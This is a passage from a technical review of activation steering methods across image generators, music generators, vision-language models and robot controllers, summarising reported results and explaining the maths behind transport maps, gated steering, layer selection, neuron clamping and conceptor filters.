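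The formula gives a different result for cross-attention, where image tokens attend only to text. Shifting every key by the same amount has no effect there, because the attention weights must still sum to one. Meral and colleagues tested this on the video model Wan2.1. Adding a constant to the input of the keys alone recovered −8% of the gain, statistically indistinguishable from zero, while adding one to the whole text input of each block recovered 108%. A vector that works in a model with joint attention may therefore do nothing at the corresponding place in a model with cross-attention.

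### One procedure for language and images

Most steering starts from examples of a concept, so RL-tuned models are a special case. The Activation Transport method of Rodríguez and colleagues uses the same procedure for text and images, which allows an unusually direct comparison between them. For each activation separately, the method sorts the values recorded on source examples (such as toxic sentences) and on target examples (such as harmless ones), pairs them in order, and fits a straight line $T(a)=\omega a+\beta$. If the source values are 2, 4 and 6 and the target values are 5, 6 and 7, the line is $T(a)=0.5a+4$. This line maps 6 to 7, whereas adding the mean difference of 2 would give 8, which is above every target value.

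The strength $\lambda$ then mixes the old value with the new one:

$$a\leftarrow(1-\lambda)\,a+\lambda\,T(a).$$

Setting $\lambda=1$ moves the activation all the way to the target distribution, so it is a natural value to try first. The method fits the maps one layer at a time, with the maps for earlier layers already applied.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared it with a version of inference-time intervention (ITI), which adds a constant vector taken from a linear classifier. For text, they measured toxic continuations and correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. For SDXL, they used CLIP to check whether pictures had a requested style, such as cyberpunk or watercolour.

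| Task | Model | No steering | ITI | Best strength for ITI | Transport at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | Gemma-2-2B | 4.17% | 0.74% | 8 | 0.56% |
| Toxic continuations | Llama 3 8B | 5.80% | 1.60% | 3 | 1.35% |
| TruthfulQA, correct | Gemma-2-2B | 21.1% | 24.5% | 2 | 26.0% |
| TruthfulQA, correct | Llama 3 8B | 25.5% | 30.1% | 2 | 33.2% |
| Pictures in the style | SDXL | about 12% | | 2 | about 95% |

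At full strength, the SDXL pictures kept about 80% of their similarity to the original prompt. Transport also worked best at $\lambda=1$ on a fast version of Flux.1, where ITI's best strength was 1. The transport maps are only slightly better than ITI on some text tasks. Their clearer advantage is that one setting works across tasks and types of model, while ITI's best strength varied eightfold. A plain mean shift, fitted layer by layer in the same way, was almost as good on toxicity and TruthfulQA, but needed a strength of about 2.5 to add a topic to text.

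The transport maps needed few changes to work on images. The researchers fitted the maps to activations averaged over positions in the image, then applied the maps at each position separately. They steered the normalisation layers of the U-Net in SDXL and the outputs of most residual layers in Flux.1. Some other text steering methods worked poorly on images. AURA, which reduces toxicity by multiplying selected activations by a factor below one, produced noisy images. ITI could add a style but failed to remove objects. Image generators often draw a pink elephant when prompted for a scene without one, and ITI removed it only at strengths that also destroyed the rest of the picture. The transport maps removed it while keeping more of the scene.

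*LinEAS* (2025) trains the maps for all layers together, using 32 examples on each side, whereas the earlier image experiments used 2,048 prompts. It applies them to five styles in DMD2, an image generator with a single denoising step. Joint training is closer to Meral and colleagues' method, but it is not always better than averaging. In a later comparison on toxic text, with the same limits on how much ability the models could lose, the *LinEAS* maps left less toxicity than mean-difference vectors on one of three language models and more on the other two.

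That comparison comes from *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026), which adds a gate to existing steering methods. A linear classifier estimates the probability that each token shows the unwanted property, and the method scales the steering by that probability. On the smallest of the three language models, mean-difference vectors reduced toxicity from 25.5% to 13.7%, and the gated version reduced it to 8.6%.

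The image test used harmless stand-ins for unwanted content. The researchers steered DMD2 to blur a picture only if it contained, for instance, a banana. The ungated vector blurred every picture about equally, while the gated one mainly affected those with the target object, though it usually blurred the whole picture rather than just the object. In the text examples, the gate was strongest at the tokens most related to bananas. The classifier learns from averages over a whole sentence or picture in both cases, so the averaging alone can't explain why the gate is less precise in images. DMD2 is a U-Net, and a gate in a diffusion transformer might behave differently.

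### Choosing layers for choices the prompt leaves open

All of these methods can steer many layers at once, but they may not need to. In *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?*, Zaleska, Popek and colleagues (2026) studied choices that the prompt leaves open, such as the gender of the person in "a photo of a person". They generated pictures from such prompts, labelled them with a classifier, and trained linear probes to predict the label from each layer's activations.

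Probes worked better after self-attention layers, which pass information between parts of the image, than after cross-attention layers, which bring in the prompt. This makes sense if the choice comes from the starting noise, because early hints of a hairstyle in one place and make-up in another have to become one consistent person, which requires passing information between those places.

The researchers then used the probe directions as steering vectors in Stable Diffusion 1.5, choosing the direction at random for each batch to balance the results. They measured how far the resulting mix of people was from an even mix, where 0 is perfect balance.

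| Distance from an even mix | Gender | Age | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.564 | 0.752 | 0.558 |
| Steering after cross-attention | 0.365 | 0.612 | 0.428 |
| Steering after self-attention | 0.085 | 0.273 | 0.298 |

CASteer removed concepts very effectively by steering cross-attention, but most of those concepts appeared in the prompt or could be named in contrasting prompts. The right place to steer a concept may depend on whether it comes from the prompt or from the noise.

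Zaleska and colleagues steered 100 SDXL pictures, generated from the prompt "a photo of the USA president", towards Barack Obama. Steering all 70 self-attention layers succeeded in 91% of them but changed the rest of the picture a lot, with a CLIP similarity to the original of 0.779. Steering only the 20 layers with the best probes succeeded in 83% and kept a similarity of 0.893. Steering 20 random layers succeeded in 51%, but the model draws Obama for some seeds without steering, so steering may not have caused all of these successes. For the diffusion transformer SANA, the evidence is example pictures, in which steering six of the 20 self-attention layers changed the background less than steering all of them.

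### Steering music generators

In music, the case for steering only a few layers is stronger, because the researchers tested directly which layers affect the output. Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026), in *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, studied three generators: AudioLDM2, which has a U-Net, and Stable Audio Open and Ace-Step, which are transformers. They ran each model on a prompt such as one asking for a trumpet, but gave a single cross-attention layer the keys and values from the same prompt with a violin. The impact of layer $\ell$ is

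$$I_\ell=\frac{s_\ell-s_0}{s_{\mathrm{all}}-s_0},$$

where $s$ measures how much the result sounds like a violin when the new prompt reaches only that layer ($s_\ell$), no layer ($s_0$) or every layer ($s_{\mathrm{all}}$).

A few layers accounted for most of the effect in all three models. In Ace-Step, two of the 24 layers scored 0.29 and 0.49 on average, and no other scored above 0.09. The same layers mattered for instruments, genre, mood, tempo and the singer's gender. Earlier studies of image generators, by contrast, had found largely separate layers for different kinds of concept.

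The researchers then steered Ace-Step on nine concepts, with a separate vector for each denoising step. A stronger vector adds more of the concept but changes more of the music, so they plotted these two effects against each other and scored each method by the area under the curve.

| Method on Ace-Step | Score, all layers | Score, two chosen layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-difference vectors | 0.075 | 0.104 |
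| AUSteer (adapted) | 0.081 | 0.096 |
| SAE features | | 0.118 |
| Concept Sliders (trained LoRA) | 0.086 | about 0.07 |
| Changing the prompt partway through | 0.084 | about 0.07 |

The margins of error overlap, so the order of the top three is uncertain. On a second audio measure, Concept Sliders scored nearly as well as those three. But when listeners judged how well the change fitted the music, they also preferred mean-difference vectors in two layers to vectors in all layers, by 47% to 15% with the rest tied. Steering only the other 22 layers often added little or none of the concept, so most of the vectors in the all-layer version altered the music without helping much. Production quality stayed within 0.16 points of the original 7.40 at every strength tested.

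Finding the layers takes more computation than finding the vectors. Staniszewski and colleagues estimate that the search on Ace-Step needs about 70,000 generated clips and 33 hours on one processor, but it only has to be done once per model.

AUSteer, a recent method from language models, failed when they applied it literally. It looks for individual activations that a concept consistently raises or lowers, and gives each a score $\beta_j$ between −1 and 1. It then multiplies the selected activations:

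$$h_j\leftarrow h_j\,(1+\alpha\beta_j).$$

In Ace-Step, this produced essentially no gain. For rap against sung vocals, the score was −0.008. Staniszewski and colleagues kept the same scores but added them, as in ordinary activation addition:

$$h_j\leftarrow h_j+\alpha\beta_j.$$

The score for the same concept rose to 0.219. They do not explain the difference, but the formulas suggest a reason. A positive $\beta_j$ means the concept raises the activation, but multiplication raises it only if it is already positive. With $\alpha\beta_j=0.5$, an activation of 2 becomes 3, but −2 becomes −3, which is the wrong direction, and 0 does not change. Addition raises all three by 0.5. This might also partly explain why AURA failed on images, since it too only multiplies. Transport maps multiply as well, but they also add a term that moves the result towards the target.

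The adapted AUSteer still had trouble choosing layers. For piano, it placed 59% of its selected activations in layer 22 and only 2.4% in the two layers that the search had identified. Restricting it to those two layers raised its score from 0.049 to 0.102. The piano is evidently easy to detect in layer 22, but changing the activations there has little effect on the sound. Zaleska and colleagues also chose layers by how clearly a probe could detect the outcome, so their choice could have the same weakness. Swapping in a different prompt tests a layer's effect more directly, but it may be less suitable for choices the prompt leaves open. Zaleska and colleagues' probes were about 71% accurate, where chance is 50%, at telling activations produced by "a photo of a woman" from those produced when the model drew a woman but the prompt didn't specify one.

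## Text-derived vectors in vision-language models

Vision-language models take images as input and answer in text. Most contain a language model that was first trained on text alone, so researchers can use them to test directly whether vectors derived from text also work on images. These vectors change the models' answers about what an image shows. But in the main experiments on accuracy, much of the gain came from adding the vectors to the question's text rather than to the image.

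### How a picture enters a language model

The usual design, which also underlies many robot controllers, has three parts. An image encoder, often CLIP's, divides the picture into patches and computes a list of features $f_i$ for each. A projection layer $P$ converts each list into a vector of the width that the language model expects. The language model then reads these image tokens in the same sequence as the word tokens $e_j$:

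$$[\,P(f_1),\dots,P(f_N),\;e_1,\dots,e_T\,].$$

A 224-by-224-pixel image, cut into 14-by-14-pixel patches, gives 256 image tokens. These tokens then pass through the same weights as word tokens and have the same kind of residual stream.

Some developers freeze the language model and train only the projection layer, which must learn to produce vectors that the text model can already use. Others also fine-tune the language model, starting from its text-only weights. In both cases, a direction that represents "red" in text may represent much the same thing in an image token. It may also not carry over, because the vectors for image tokens could lie in a different region of activation space, have a different length, or become readable only in later layers.

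Image and text activations lie far apart. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (Zeng, Subramani and colleagues, 2026) examined three models that generate both text and images with the same weights. In the middle layers of one of them, UniAR, the average activation for happy pictures was more than ten times closer to the average for sad pictures than to the average for happy sentences. Yet the happy-minus-sad vectors from pictures and from sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.47, while the similarity for random directions stayed within about 0.03 of zero.

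Subtraction explains how both can be true. Suppose an activation is roughly the sum of an offset $m$ for its modality and a part $c$ for its concept:

$$(m_{\mathrm{image}}+c_{\mathrm{happy}})-(m_{\mathrm{image}}+c_{\mathrm{sad}})=c_{\mathrm{happy}}-c_{\mathrm{sad}}.$$

The same subtraction on text removes $m_{\mathrm{text}}$ and leaves the same result, so a mean-difference vector can cross the gap as long as the concept parts agree. In UniAR, they agreed only partly for emotion, and their similarity was around zero for size, distance and left versus right. Feature clamping is more vulnerable to the gap than plain addition because it first uses the SAE to measure a feature on activations unlike those in the SAE's training data.

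Vector length is a more practical problem. *The Unseen Bias* (2025) compared image and word tokens as they entered several language models, and in every model the image tokens were much longer vectors, even after the projection layer. Each transformer block normalises its input, so the effect of adding a vector depends on its size relative to the activation. Adding a perpendicular vector of length 5 turns an activation of length 10 by 27 degrees, but one of length 100 by only 3 degrees. A steering strength that works on word tokens may therefore have almost no effect on image tokens.

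### Steering with vectors from the text backbone

Gan, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Steering Vectors Can Improve Visual Understanding in Multimodal Large Language Models*, took vectors from three text-only models and added them to vision-language models built from those models. The pairs were Gemma-2-2B and PaliGemma2-3B, Gemma-2-9B and PaliGemma2-10B, and Llama 3.1 8B and Idefics3-8B. The vectors therefore had to remain effective after further training as well as across a change of modality.

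For each of four broad concepts (spatial relations, counting, attributes and objects), the researchers collected 20 sentences and marked the word that carried the concept, such as "under" in a sentence about a book under a chair. They computed vectors from the marked words in three ways. Mean shift takes the difference between the mean activations of the marked words and the other words in the same sentences. The SAE method takes the features most active on the marked words, uses another language model to discard irrelevant ones, and averages the rest. In each layer, fewer than ten of at least 16,000 features were relevant to each concept. Linear probing reduces the activations to ten dimensions, trains a classifier to separate marked words from the others, and uses the direction that best separates them.

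A spatial vector made this way points from ordinary words towards words like "on" and "under". At most, it can make spatial information in general more prominent. It cannot supply the answer to a question about a picture, because it does not distinguish left from right. It may also encode the difference between prepositions and other kinds of word.

Gan and colleagues took a "red" SAE feature learned from text in Gemma-2-9B and added it only to the image tokens at layer 20 of PaliGemma2-10B, which was given a plain yellow-orange picture. As they increased the steering strength, the model's most probable colour gradually shifted, first to "orange", whose probability peaked at a strength of 50, and then to "red" above 75.

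The main test used CV-Bench, a set of questions about photographs. For each model and task, Gan and colleagues tried 16 layers and six strengths on 500 to 600 questions, then tested the best combination on 150 others. They never steered the token that produces the answer. For comparison, they used a language model to write 30 prompts for the vision-language model, with instructions such as to concentrate on the positions of objects. They kept the prompt that did best on the first set of questions. The table gives the change in percentage points from mean-shift vectors and from the best prompt.

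| Model and task | Unsteered accuracy | Word tokens steered | Image tokens steered | Both steered | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2-3B, spatial | 76.0% | +7.3 | +2.7 | +5.3 | −2.0 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, spatial | 79.3% | +4.0 | −0.7 | +4.0 | −2.0 |
| Idefics3-8B, spatial | 73.3% | +6.7 | +3.3 | +7.3 | +2.0 |
| PaliGemma2-3B, counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +2.7 | +2.7 | +1.3 |
| PaliGemma2-10B, counting | 63.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
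| Idefics3-8B, counting | 59.3% | +0.7 | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0.0 |

On spatial questions, steering only the text tokens produced most or all of the gain. That gain is still useful, but it is weaker evidence that text directions work on images, because the vectors came from text tokens and were applied to text tokens. Counting improved slightly more when the vectors were applied to the image tokens. But with 150 questions, 0.7 percentage points is one answer, and the largest counting gain from any method, 3.3 points, is five answers. On PaliGemma2-10B, SAE vectors produced no improvement on spatial questions and at most one extra correct answer in counting.

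Gan and colleagues then kept the layers and strengths from CV-Bench and tested the method on five other datasets, using 25 or 50 examples from each to choose which tokens to steer. These are the average gains across the three models, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Task | Prompting | Probe | SAE | Mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What'sUp-A | Positions of household objects | +0.2 | +6.3 | +7.5 | +6.3 |
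| What'sUp-B | The same, with objects closer in size | +0.8 | +0.8 | +1.0 | +3.8 |
| BLINK | Choosing the box that fits an object | +0.7 | +1.0 | +2.8 | +3.8 |
| CLEVR | Counting simple shapes | +2.7 | +9.9 | +16.9 | +19.6 |
| Super-CLEVR | Counting in harder scenes | +0.9 | +1.5 | +1.9 | +4.3 |

Mean shift failed in several cases despite its average gain. It lowered Idefics3's accuracy on What'sUp-A by 0.3 points and changed the accuracy of both PaliGemma2 models on What'sUp-B by at most 0.3 points. Excluding CLEVR reduces the average gain from 7.6 to about 4.5 points.

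Most of the CLEVR gain came from Idefics3, which rose from 59.8% to 94.0%. Without steering, the model had scored higher on the harder Super-CLEVR (66.5%), so its low CLEVR score may have had some cause other than an inability to count, and steering may have corrected that instead. All three kinds of vector added at least 24 points for this model, so the exact direction may not have mattered much. The comparisons don't include a random vector of equal length, which would help to settle this. On CV-Bench, a vector for attributes also improved PaliGemma2-3B's answers to spatial questions, another sign that the gains are not entirely specific to the concept.

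Prompting did far worse here than on AxBench, but the tasks are very different. On AxBench, a prompt can directly request the concept being tested. A question about which object is on the left already requires the model to consider positions, so a prompt reminding it to do so adds little.

### Where image tokens come to resemble text

SAEs trained on text can help find the layers where text-derived vectors should work. In *How Visual Representations Map to Language Feature Space in Multimodal LLMs*, Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025) connected a frozen CLIP encoder to a frozen Gemma-2-2B through a single trained linear layer. The language model didn't change, so its existing SAEs still fitted its text activations, and poor results on image tokens had to come from the images.

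In early layers, the SAEs reconstructed image tokens poorly and needed too many features. Venhoff and colleagues also asked a judge model whether the most active features described anything in the picture. All three measures converged around layer 18 of 26, which suggests that image tokens resemble text only in the last third of the network. *Line of Sight* (2025) likewise reports that human raters found more features with matching image and text meanings in later layers. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) studied another model, LLaVA 1.5, and found that for most of the object classes examined, pictures of the class and words for it shared some of their most active features.

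In *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, Kravets, Li and colleagues (2026) found late alignment in two Gemma models but not in Llama 3.1 8B, where the image tokens did not fit the text SAEs at any depth.

They also tested whether a poor fit prevents steering. They added or subtracted text SAE directions at the image tokens covering one object, in the first two or three layers, to try to make the model omit the object from its description or name a different one. With an ordinary projection layer, 67% to 100% of attempts failed, depending on the models and the task.

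Kravets and colleagues then retrained the projection layer with an extra penalty. If $e_\ell$ is an image token at layer $\ell$, the penalty is the SAE's average error over the set $M$ of the first five layers:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\mathrm{answer}}+\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{\ell\in M}\big\|\mathrm{SAE}_\ell(e_\ell)-e_\ell\big\|^2.$$

This made image tokens fit the text SAEs from the first layer. It greatly improved steering with DINOv2, an image encoder trained without text, but not with CLIP.

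| Failures per 100 attempts | Removing, ordinary | Removing, retrained | Replacing, ordinary | Replacing, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B | 88 | 4 | 97 | 13 |
| DINOv2 and Llama 3.1 8B | 100 | 18 | 99 | 7 |
| CLIP and Gemma-2-2B | 67 | 78 | 78 | 89 |

CLIP's failures probably occur because information about an object is often not in the image tokens that cover it, so editing those tokens has little effect. With Gemma-2-2B, the token that most strongly activated an object's feature lay on that object 93% of the time for DINOv2 but only 20% of the time for CLIP.

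With DINOv2, these edits also beat steering SAE features inside the image encoder, scoring 1.43 against 1.06 for removal and 1.46 against 0.99 for replacement on a scale from 0 to 2. But they require retraining the projection layer, which takes about 200 hours of processor time, so they don't steer an unmodified model.

The failures with ordinary projection layers apply only to the first few layers, and other evidence suggests that even early image tokens are readable when compared with the right text. In *LatentLens* (2026), Krojer, Nayak and colleagues stored the activations of words from about three million captions at several depths of each language model. For each image token, they found the words with the most similar activations and asked a judge model whether any of them described the picture. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, 68% of image tokens were readable. Earlier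 methods, which compared the tokens with the model's input or output vocabulary, gave 32% and 24% respectively.

The words most similar to an early-layer image token usually came from a middle layer, often 8 or 16, and the image tokens changed little with depth. This offers another explanation for the findings of Venhoff and colleagues. An SAE trained on early-layer text activations may fail on early-layer image tokens because those tokens already resemble text activations from later layers. Text and image activations would then become more similar with depth mainly because the text activations change.

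Krojer and colleagues also found that most image tokens were readable in a Llama 3 model, which appears to conflict with the result for Llama 3.1. However, the two studies used different measures. Cosine similarity ignores length but the SAE's squared error doesn't, so an image token with a suitable direction but the wrong length can pass the first test and fail the second. Krojer and colleagues didn't test whether these interpretations affect the model's answers.

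An edit to image tokens can come too late as well as too early. Image tokens influence the answer only when attention layers pass their information to later words, so an edit made after that has no effect. The best place to try is therefore the middle of the network, up to perhaps two-thirds of its depth. Gan and colleagues made their colour edits at layers 17 to 20, which fits this pattern. Zeng and colleagues also found that text vectors affected images most strongly when added in the middle layers of the models they studied.

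The best setting for spatial questions on PaliGemma2-3B was layer 5 with a strength of 1.0. This looks like an exception, but most of the gain came from word tokens, which have no image-to-text mismatch to overcome. The search also included no earlier layer or greater strength, so a better setting may lie outside its range. For image tokens, Krojer and colleagues' results suggest that one could also take a vector from a middle layer of the text model and add it at an earlier layer. Gan and colleagues always took the vector from the layer they edited.

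### Comparing text-derived and image-derived vectors

Emotion allows a fairer comparison, because both stories and faces can express it. In *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, Xing, Liu and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for six emotions from stories and, separately, from pictures. They added the vectors only to the image tokens, about two-thirds of the way through each of three models, as the models processed photographs of faces. To avoid the problem of vector length, they set the strength as a fraction $s$ of the average activation length at that layer.

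In Qwen3-VL, image-derived vectors at $s=0.5$ raised the log-probability of the intended emotion by an average of 4.96, making it roughly 140 times more likely. They lowered the log-probability of the other five emotions by an average of 1.43. Text-derived vectors had similar effects in all three models. Random vectors of the same length, a control missing from the work on spatial relations and counting, had almost no effect. The effect of steering was also specific to emotion. In one test, steering changed the model's judgement of emotion on 47% of the images, but its judgement of gender on only 2%.

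The text and image vectors for the same emotion had cosine similarities of only 0.15 to 0.31. This need not be a contradiction. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and share a component of length 0.5 along a direction $u$, while the rest of each vector is unrelated to the other:

$$v_{\mathrm{text}}=0.5\,u+r_{\mathrm{text}},\qquad v_{\mathrm{image}}=0.5\,u+r_{\mathrm{image}}.$$

Their cosine similarity is then 0.25, but they have equal components along $u$. If the model's answer depends mainly on $u$, they will have nearly the same effect. Xing and colleagues found something like this when they split each of Qwen3-VL's vectors into two parts, one inside a subspace common to many sources and models and one outside it. The part inside steered slightly better than the whole vector, and the part outside had very little effect.

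Emotion may transfer especially well compared with other concepts. Zeng and colleagues tested eight concepts in models that generate both text and images, transferring vectors from text to images and from images to text. They measured each transferred vector's effect as a fraction of the effect of a vector derived from the target modality, so a score of 1 means the two worked equally well.

| Concept | Text vector steering images | Image vector steering text |
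|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Colour | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| Near or far | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Clean or dirty | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Young or old | 1.45 | 0.60 |
| Small or large | 1.12 | 0.32 |
| Left or right | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The values above 1 arise partly because vectors computed from images steered images poorly in two of the three models, so text vectors beat them without being especially strong. In UniAR, where image vectors worked well, text vectors recovered 84% of their effect in the middle layers. The models also differ in their image tokens, which complicates the comparison. UniAR's tokens come from an encoder already aligned with language, while the other two models use tokens designed to reconstruct pixels.

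Steering between left and right failed almost everywhere, and only image vectors steering images in UniAR had moderate success. This may be partly because Zeng and colleagues averaged over all the image tokens, which discards information about where objects are. The failure is compatible with the gains on spatial questions, because making positions more prominent is different from moving an object to the left.

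Some vectors transferred in less predictable ways. A vector for formal versus colloquial wording changed the clothing and interior design in generated images. A vector for low image resolution made the model write shorter texts, with words like "blurry" and expressions of confusion.

Text vectors are a sensible first choice for concepts that language describes well, particularly since it is much easier to produce two sentences that differ in one respect than two such pictures. Image vectors are more promising for layout and for how well the model uses the picture.

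### Steering against invented objects

Vision-language models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture. A steering vector that reduces this error is hard to derive from text alone, because a sentence like "there is a fork on the table" can be true of one photograph and false of another. Most methods for this problem therefore use images, or pairs of images and answers.

*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) subtracts activations on images with added noise from activations on clean ones. Adding the resulting vector is meant to make the model rely more on the image. The method also computes a set of truthfulness vectors by comparing factual examples with ones that tend to produce invented details, then selects among them based on the meaning of the current input. VTI, an earlier method, adds separate precomputed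 vectors to the image encoder and the language model.

Other methods concentrate on particular tokens. *GrAInS* (2026) identifies the image and word tokens that most influence whether the model prefers a good answer to a bad one, and builds its vectors from them. On LLaVA-1.6-7B, it reduced the hallucination score on the benchmark MMHal-Bench by about 18%, from 0.624 to 0.514, without loss of fluency or general ability. *Steer Where It Matters* (2026) adjusts the steering for each token according to how sensitive that token is to the image.

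None of these results compares image-based vectors with text-only ones on the same model and benchmark. The advantage of images here depends mainly on the kind of information the task requires.

Making image tokens more like text does not reliably improve a model's ability to identify objects. Kravets and colleagues also tested their retrained projection layers on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if particular objects are present in a picture. The F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed objects, rose from 78.5 to 83.3 for DINOv2 with Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 82.5 to 77.0 for CLIP with Gemma-2-9B. Subtracting a text direction can also introduce new errors. With DINOv2 and Gemma-2-2B, 49 of the 96 successful removals produced descriptions with other details that were not in the picture. In one case, the researchers removed a cat on a couch from the model's description,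 and the model described a person sitting there instead.

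## Robot controllers built on vision-language models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) controls a robot from camera images and a written instruction such as "place penguin in basket". Developers usually take a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on recorded robot movements. The original model has directions for words such as "slow" and "up". Some of these directions remain after the extra training and can still be used to change how the arm moves, but doing this without making the arm fail at its task has proved much harder.

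### Two ways of producing a movement

Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA and π0-FAST, repurpose rarely used tokens to represent movements and predict these action tokens instead of words. An edit to the residual stream can therefore affect the output much as it does in a language model.

Others, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, have a separate action expert, a smaller transformer that reads the vision-language model's activations and generates movements by denoising. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes π0.5's expert as having 18 layers and refining a noisy chunk of several future actions. The robot carries out some or all of the chunk, and then the model receives a new image. An edit to the vision-language model can affect the arm's movements only through the activations that the expert reads.

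### Clamping neurons that stand for words

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered individual neurons in the MLP layers. An MLP's output is a sum of fixed vectors $w_i$, each weighted by the activation $m_i$ of one neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i(x)\,w_i.$$

Multiplying $w_i$ by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the neuron makes more likely. The researchers chose a set $S$ of neurons whose top tokens included a word such as "slow", and held their activations at a constant $\alpha$. This adds $\sum_{i\in S}(\alpha-m_i(x))\,w_i$ to the stream. The method is feature clamping applied to neurons instead of SAE features, and it needs no training data.

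Word-like neurons remain after robot training. In a sample of ten neurons per layer, the top tokens formed recognisable patterns about as often in the robot model π0 as in PaliGemma, the vision-language model it came from. Action tokens appeared at every depth but were most common in the last layer.

In simulation, the researchers steered OpenVLA on ten long household tasks from LIBERO, a robot benchmark. Steering with "fast" neurons moved the gripper 27.7% further on average than steering with "slow" ones, though this figure doesn't compare either steered version with the normal model. Clamping "up" neurons in the later half of the network had nearly as much effect as clamping them at all depths, while clamping those in the earlier half had almost no effect.

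The tests on a real arm used π0-FAST, fine-tuned on demonstrations that varied in height or speed but whose instructions did not mention either. Clamping six "low" neurons produced the lowest movements, and clamping six "slow" or "safe" neurons produced the slowest. Clamping the "high" or "fast" neurons left the arm close to its normal behaviour, as did clamping six random neurons. The random-neuron result suggests that the low and slow effects depended on which neurons were clamped. Adding the words to the prompt had a weaker effect than steering, but the fine-tuning instructions had never used them that way.

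For the speed test, Häon and colleagues ran every version of the model on the same images but executed only the unsteered model's actions. The result therefore shows which movement a steered model would choose next, but not how it would behave once its own movements changed the images it receives. They also did not report task success rates.

### Feedback and the cost to the task

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) treats a robot concept as a property of the physical state after the robot acts, such as the gripper's height. Such a property is harder to steer than a property of the model's output. If steering raises the arm, the next image shows it higher than in the demonstrations, and the policy may lower it again.

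Small errors also accumulate. If steering adds a 1% risk of an unrecoverable mistake, such as dropping a mug, to each chunk of actions, a run of 50 chunks has only a 61% chance of avoiding one. Steered text tolerates errors better, since an awkward sentence does it little harm.

Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, measured this cost. They clamped neurons in OpenVLA at fixed values to make the arm move higher or faster, then replaced the fixed value with one that a controller adjusts as the robot moves. Their simpler controller, known as PID, sets the value from the error $e_t$, the gap between the target and the current height or speed:

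$$\alpha_t=K_Pe_t+K_I\sum_{\tau\le t}e_\tau+K_D(e_t-e_{t-1}).$$

The three terms respond to the present error, the accumulated error and the latest change in the error. The other controller is a small network trained with RL separately for each task, with rewards for both the steering goal and task success. These are averages over the four LIBERO task sets.

| Steering | Height (m) | Success, height steering | Speed (cm/s) | Success, speed steering |
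|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 71% | 14.2 | 71% |
| Fixed at 5 | 0.79 | 71% | 14.4 | 72% |
| Fixed at 10 | 0.79 | 71% | 14.1 | 58% |
| Fixed at 20 | 0.76 | 27% | 12.3 | 2% |
| PID | 0.79 | 71% | 14.3 | 73% |
| RL | 0.79 | 74% | 14.2 | 76% |

Strong clamping ruined the policy without raising its average height or speed. The controllers kept the success rate but barely changed either average, so on these tasks they mostly avoided harm by steering very little. The effect may have been small because PID gave the same value to all the neurons found by searching for "up", "down", "left", "right", "forward" and "backward", so opposite directions could have cancelled out.

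The controllers did better on simulated pick-and-place tasks from another dataset, BridgeData V2. The RL version raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40% to 48.9%. A fixed value of 20 reached 25.2 cm/s but only 14.9% success. Some of the RL version's gain in success may come from training the controller on the task itself.

Babu and colleagues argue that speed is especially hard to steer because it depends on several observations, and the policy works from only one. But a single forward pass does determine the size of the next movement, and the "slow" neurons changed that size.

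*Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) adjusts the strength using the activations instead of the robot's motion. If a linear probe reads a quantity as $f(h)=w\cdot h+b$, the smallest vector that moves the reading to a target $\xi$ is

$$u=\frac{\xi-f(h)}{\|w\|^2}\,w.$$

The method makes no edit when the probe's reading is already in the desired range. It guarantees that the reading stays in that range, but doesn't guarantee the arm's position. *STAR* (2026), another method, takes a simpler precaution and edits less when the robot makes contact, turns its gripper or makes fine adjustments.

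### COAST: a filter from successful and failed runs

Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, try to make a policy succeed more often rather than move differently. Instead of a vector, they use a conceptor, a matrix that works as a soft filter. They record activations from one layer in the part of the model that produces actions, subtract the average, and compute the covariance matrix $R$. The conceptor is

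$$C=R\,(R+a^{-2}I)^{-1},$$

where $a$ controls how much the filter lets through. Along a principal component with variance $\nu$, it multiplies the activation by $\nu/(\nu+a^{-2})$. Directions that vary a lot pass almost unchanged, and those that vary little shrink towards zero.

COAST computes one filter from successful runs, $C_s$, and one from failures, $C_f$. It then combines them to keep directions that are prominent in successes but not in failures:

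$$C_{\mathrm{steer}}=\big(C_s^{-1}+(I-C_f)^{-1}-I\big)^{-1}.$$

If both filters have the same principal components, this can be worked out one direction at a time. A direction with weight 0.9 in successes and 0.1 in failures gets a combined weight of 0.82, while one with weight 0.9 in both gets 0.10. The steered activation mixes the original with the filtered version:

$$h\leftarrow(1-\beta)\,h+\beta\,C_{\mathrm{steer}}h.$$

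At $\beta=0.1$, a typical setting, the two directions shrink to 98% and 91% of their original size. Most other directions also shrink by roughly 9%, and the next normalisation layer largely reverses uniform shrinkage, so the main effect is to make the success directions about 8% stronger relative to the rest. COAST uses none of the information in a mean-difference vector, because the covariance calculation removes each group's average.

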